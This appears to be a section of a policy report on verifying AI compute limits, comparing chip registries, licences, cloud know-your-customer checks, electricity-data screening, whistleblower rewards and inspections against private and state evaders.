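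The bill would leave many chips uncovered. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes committee text that applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so the text doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States. The Commerce Department could also choose inspections instead of signals from the chip. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft excludes consumer hardware, so the gaming cards in step five would remain untracked.

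A time-limited licence goes further than a location check. An authority signs a digital permit for a set period, and the chip stops working when the permit expires unless the owner renews it. A smuggled chip would become useless even if nobody found it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect licences to reduce the need for on-site inspectors. But current accelerators lack the feature, and most chips already sold would need suitable firmware to support it.

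Licensing also gives whoever signs the permits the power to switch off other people's computers. Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster's original plan would have stopped unlicensed chips from booting, whereas CSIS describes a draft that avoids mandatory kill switches. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any such enforcement action.

For older chips, overseers could attach a separate secure processor that checks what the chip does and controls which other chips it may connect to. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that designing and testing one version would take under two years, after which technicians could fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues expect determined states to get around both built-in and attached devices until researchers make substantial progress on security.

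### Customer checks in the cloud

A registry of chip owners misses developers that rent chips, so cloud providers have to know their customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) borrows this idea from banking. Providers would verify identities, look for one organisation posing as several customers, and share information to spot someone buying from several providers. The paper also warns about shell companies. Kryś and colleagues consider compute structuring across several clouds hard to detect unless the providers share information.

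Seferis and Fist (2026) give the most detailed design in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. It uses records that cloud companies mostly keep already, such as the number of chips, the duration of the job and the network traffic, so nobody has to read the customer's code. The procedure has two stages:

1. The provider compares each job's total operations, speed and internal link speed with three limits. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, and a job that exceeds any one of them counts as potential training.
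2. An overseer adds up the customer's suspicious jobs. Jobs that run one after another count together, and so do parallel jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data. If the combined operations or speed exceed a limit, an inspector investigates.

Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a job can only add activity to it, so a large training run can't look smaller than it is. This argument is convincing for a run divided into consecutive jobs. For parallel jobs, they acknowledge that the method fails if the parts can train with almost no data exchange. They judged that a thousandfold reduction in traffic would still be detectable, and noted that researchers had tested such training only on small models. Training Covenant-72B, a far larger model, has since taken roughly 4,400 times less traffic than ordinary data parallelism would, so a regulator would have to set the data limit much lower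 than they had in mind and accept more false alarms.

The method also suits high training limits much better than low ones. Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit so that an unflagged customer needs at least three to four years for a prohibited run. A run of 10^26 operations would take three years on about 1,070 H100s at their peak 16-bit speed. A run of 10^24, the draft treaty's limit, would take three years on about 11, so inspectors would have to look at nearly every customer who rents two servers (16 chips). Low limits also undermine the assumption that fewer than ten companies can host a run, since thousands of firms could host 16 chips.

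Seferis and Fist have not tested the design on real workloads, and it can't detect a developer that owns its chips. But it covers hardware already installed, and providers could begin sharing reports before any new chip reaches the market. Monitoring traffic on the public internet is a much weaker check, and no threshold should depend on it.

### Finding clusters in electricity data

Parshall tested whether electricity data could be used to find unregistered clusters. A server with eight H100s is rated at 10.2 kilowatts and uses about 80% of that in training, so 16 chips need about 16 kilowatts. Cooling adds roughly 60%, for a total of 26 kilowatts, about as much as 20 American households use.

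Parshall used a federal survey of commercial buildings, a national model of their electricity use, meter readings from about 800 buildings, recordings from two California research campuses, and power logs of real training jobs. A home is an unlikely site because of the electricity and year-round cooling needed. Of 5.9 million commercial buildings, about 943,000 average more than 25 kilowatts of electricity use.

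A cluster with its own meter still stands out among them because it runs day and night. Its load factor, the average load divided by the peak, is close to 1, compared with around 0.5 for a typical business. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month, and in the national model almost none did. If the measured share held for all 943,000 buildings, inspectors would have about 7,000 to visit. But both samples cover buildings with about twice the load of a 16-chip site, so the share among smaller buildings could differ.

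Utilities already find loads of this size. Sacramento's utility identified households that averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, a seventh of what a 16-chip site uses, and gave police lists of possible cannabis growers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued over the practice, so a similar programme for AI would need a clear legal basis. In British Columbia, growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at sites that Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility cut theft by over 80%. Much of the drop came from smart meters, because the utility was late to start comparing the electricity entering its lines with the amount customers paid for. Such comparisons also miss a cluster that pays for its electricity.

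The difficult case is a cluster that draws its power through a larger customer's meter. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much electricity as the cluster, since the increase would otherwise be noticeable. About 235,000 American sites are large enough to host 16 chips. Inspectors would visit them at random for two years, aiming for a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster:

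inspections per year = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] / 2

N is the number of possible hosts, S is the number of clusters in the run, and g is the desired chance of finding at least one cluster. Inspectors have to visit 2.3% of the hosts over the two years if the run uses 131 clusters, and 21% if it uses 13. A run spread over more sites is easier to catch because inspectors need to find only one of them.

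The table applies this to clusters of 16 H100s without a memory limit. Parshall doesn't cover 10^24 FLOP, so the first row uses the same formulas with the two clusters from step six.

| Operations | Clusters | Inspections a year if every visit finds what is there | If half of such visits miss it | If inspectors don't know the cluster size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 91,000 | 260,000 | Not estimated |
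| 10^25 | 13 | 24,112 | 48,224 | 39,966 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 2,649 | 5,297 | 6,748 |
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 267 | 534 | 804 |

The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Finding a run of 10^26 operations would take less than a tenth as many, and finding a run of 10^25 would take most of that number. Random inspections are impractical at the draft treaty's own limit. The treaty's memory limit would cut the number of inspections needed to find a 10^26 run to 1,172, because it raises the number of clusters such a run needs to 298.

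These figures depend on favourable assumptions. Parshall assumes that inspectors can trust the electricity data, which restricts the method to a government monitoring its own territory. The method also leaves out clusters that generate their own power. The main counts assume that electricity data reveal every cluster behind a host too small to hide it. A very simple screening method that Parshall tried on 804 meters missed 17% to 26% of those clusters, which would raise the number of inspections 1.9-fold. Even with perfect screening, a run of 10^25 needs about 97,000 inspections a year if inspectors don't know the cluster size and half of their visits fail.

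Parshall discloses that AI wrote the appendices, which contain the results on screening and failed visits. The formula above reproduces the main counts, but the screening result needs an independent test with better data. Newer chips will make the search harder. A server with eight B200s has the computing power of about 18 H100s and draws around 18 kilowatts with cooling, so smaller businesses could host it.

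### Informants and short-notice inspections

A large network of small clusters needs many people. Parshall estimates that each 16-chip site needs a technician about once a year, so 130 sites would occupy one or two people full-time. Electricians, internet installers and staff at each host might also notice unusual equipment. Small clusters need more chips than a single site for the same result (see step six), and the organiser has to arrange space, power and deliveries at every address.

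Suppose each person who knows about the project has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With two sites and two informed people at each, the chance of at least one report is 8%. With 130 sites, it is 99.5%. In practice the chances aren't independent, because an organiser recruits people who are loyal or share its aims, so the 99.5% figure is too high.

Rewards can make each person more likely to report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would reward reports of illegal chip exports. A drafter could offer similar rewards for reports of undeclared clusters and training runs. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as ready to use but consider their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices there are and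 how loyal they remain. Such programmes need no new hardware and cover every chip already sold.

Inspectors can use a tip, a suspicious purchase or an unusual electricity load to choose where to go, which is far more efficient than drawing addresses from a list of 235,000. They also need to arrive with little warning. Rehman criticises the Chip Security Act for requiring only "periodic" audits, which would let an owner move equipment before the auditors come. Short-notice inspections have a precedent in the New START nuclear arms treaty, which allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 per year at each other's sites.

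One cluster's records, contracts or network connections may lead inspectors to others. But training that uses the newer methods in step four can continue when a site drops out, so inspectors should visit all suspected sites at the same time.

### Private actors and states

Most of these checks depend on a government that can compel companies to cooperate. As explained in step six, a state can control what its own companies disclose, and it can also punish informants. The table roughly rates each check against both kinds of evader.

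| Check | Chips already sold | Readiness | Against private actors | Against states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry from the factory | Only if owners declare them or records show them | Existing methods are enough to start | Good for thousands of chips, weak for 32 | Useful for imported chips, weak for a state's own factories |
| Location checks | Possibly some, through software | Prototypes | Good for exported chips | Weak until the keys are secure |
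| Time-limited licences | Mostly not | Not on current chips | Potentially strong | Weak until chips resist tampering |
| Cloud customer checks | Yes | Records exist, but sharing is limited | Good near 10^26 FLOP, poor near 10^24 | Weak if the state controls the provider |
| Electricity data | Yes | Much of the data exists; no national trial | Good near 10^26 FLOP, poor near 10^24 | Unusable without trusted data |
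| Whistleblower rewards | Yes | Ready | Good for large networks | Weak across borders |
| Short-notice inspections | Yes | Ready at home | Good with a lead | Only with treaty rights |

Governments can check on a foreign state by monitoring chip exports from other countries, using their own intelligence services, and negotiating a right to inspect. Baker and colleagues point out that national intelligence may not need the other side's consent, though its findings are harder to prove to third parties. They recommend combining several independent checks so that a state would have to defeat all of them.

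The required chance of detection also differs. Parshall uses a result from the theory of inspections, by which a rational actor evades a rule only if

chance of being caught < gain / (gain + penalty)

If the gain from a forbidden model equals the penalty, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter. If the gain is nine times the penalty, it takes at least a 90% chance. Raising the target chance of detection from 95% to 99% takes only about 1.4 times as many inspections, so inspectors can aim high against a private company, where violators also face fines and prison. A powerful state may expect an enormous gain and almost no penalty. In that case, even near-certain detection won't deter it unless other governments have agreed in advance how they will respond.
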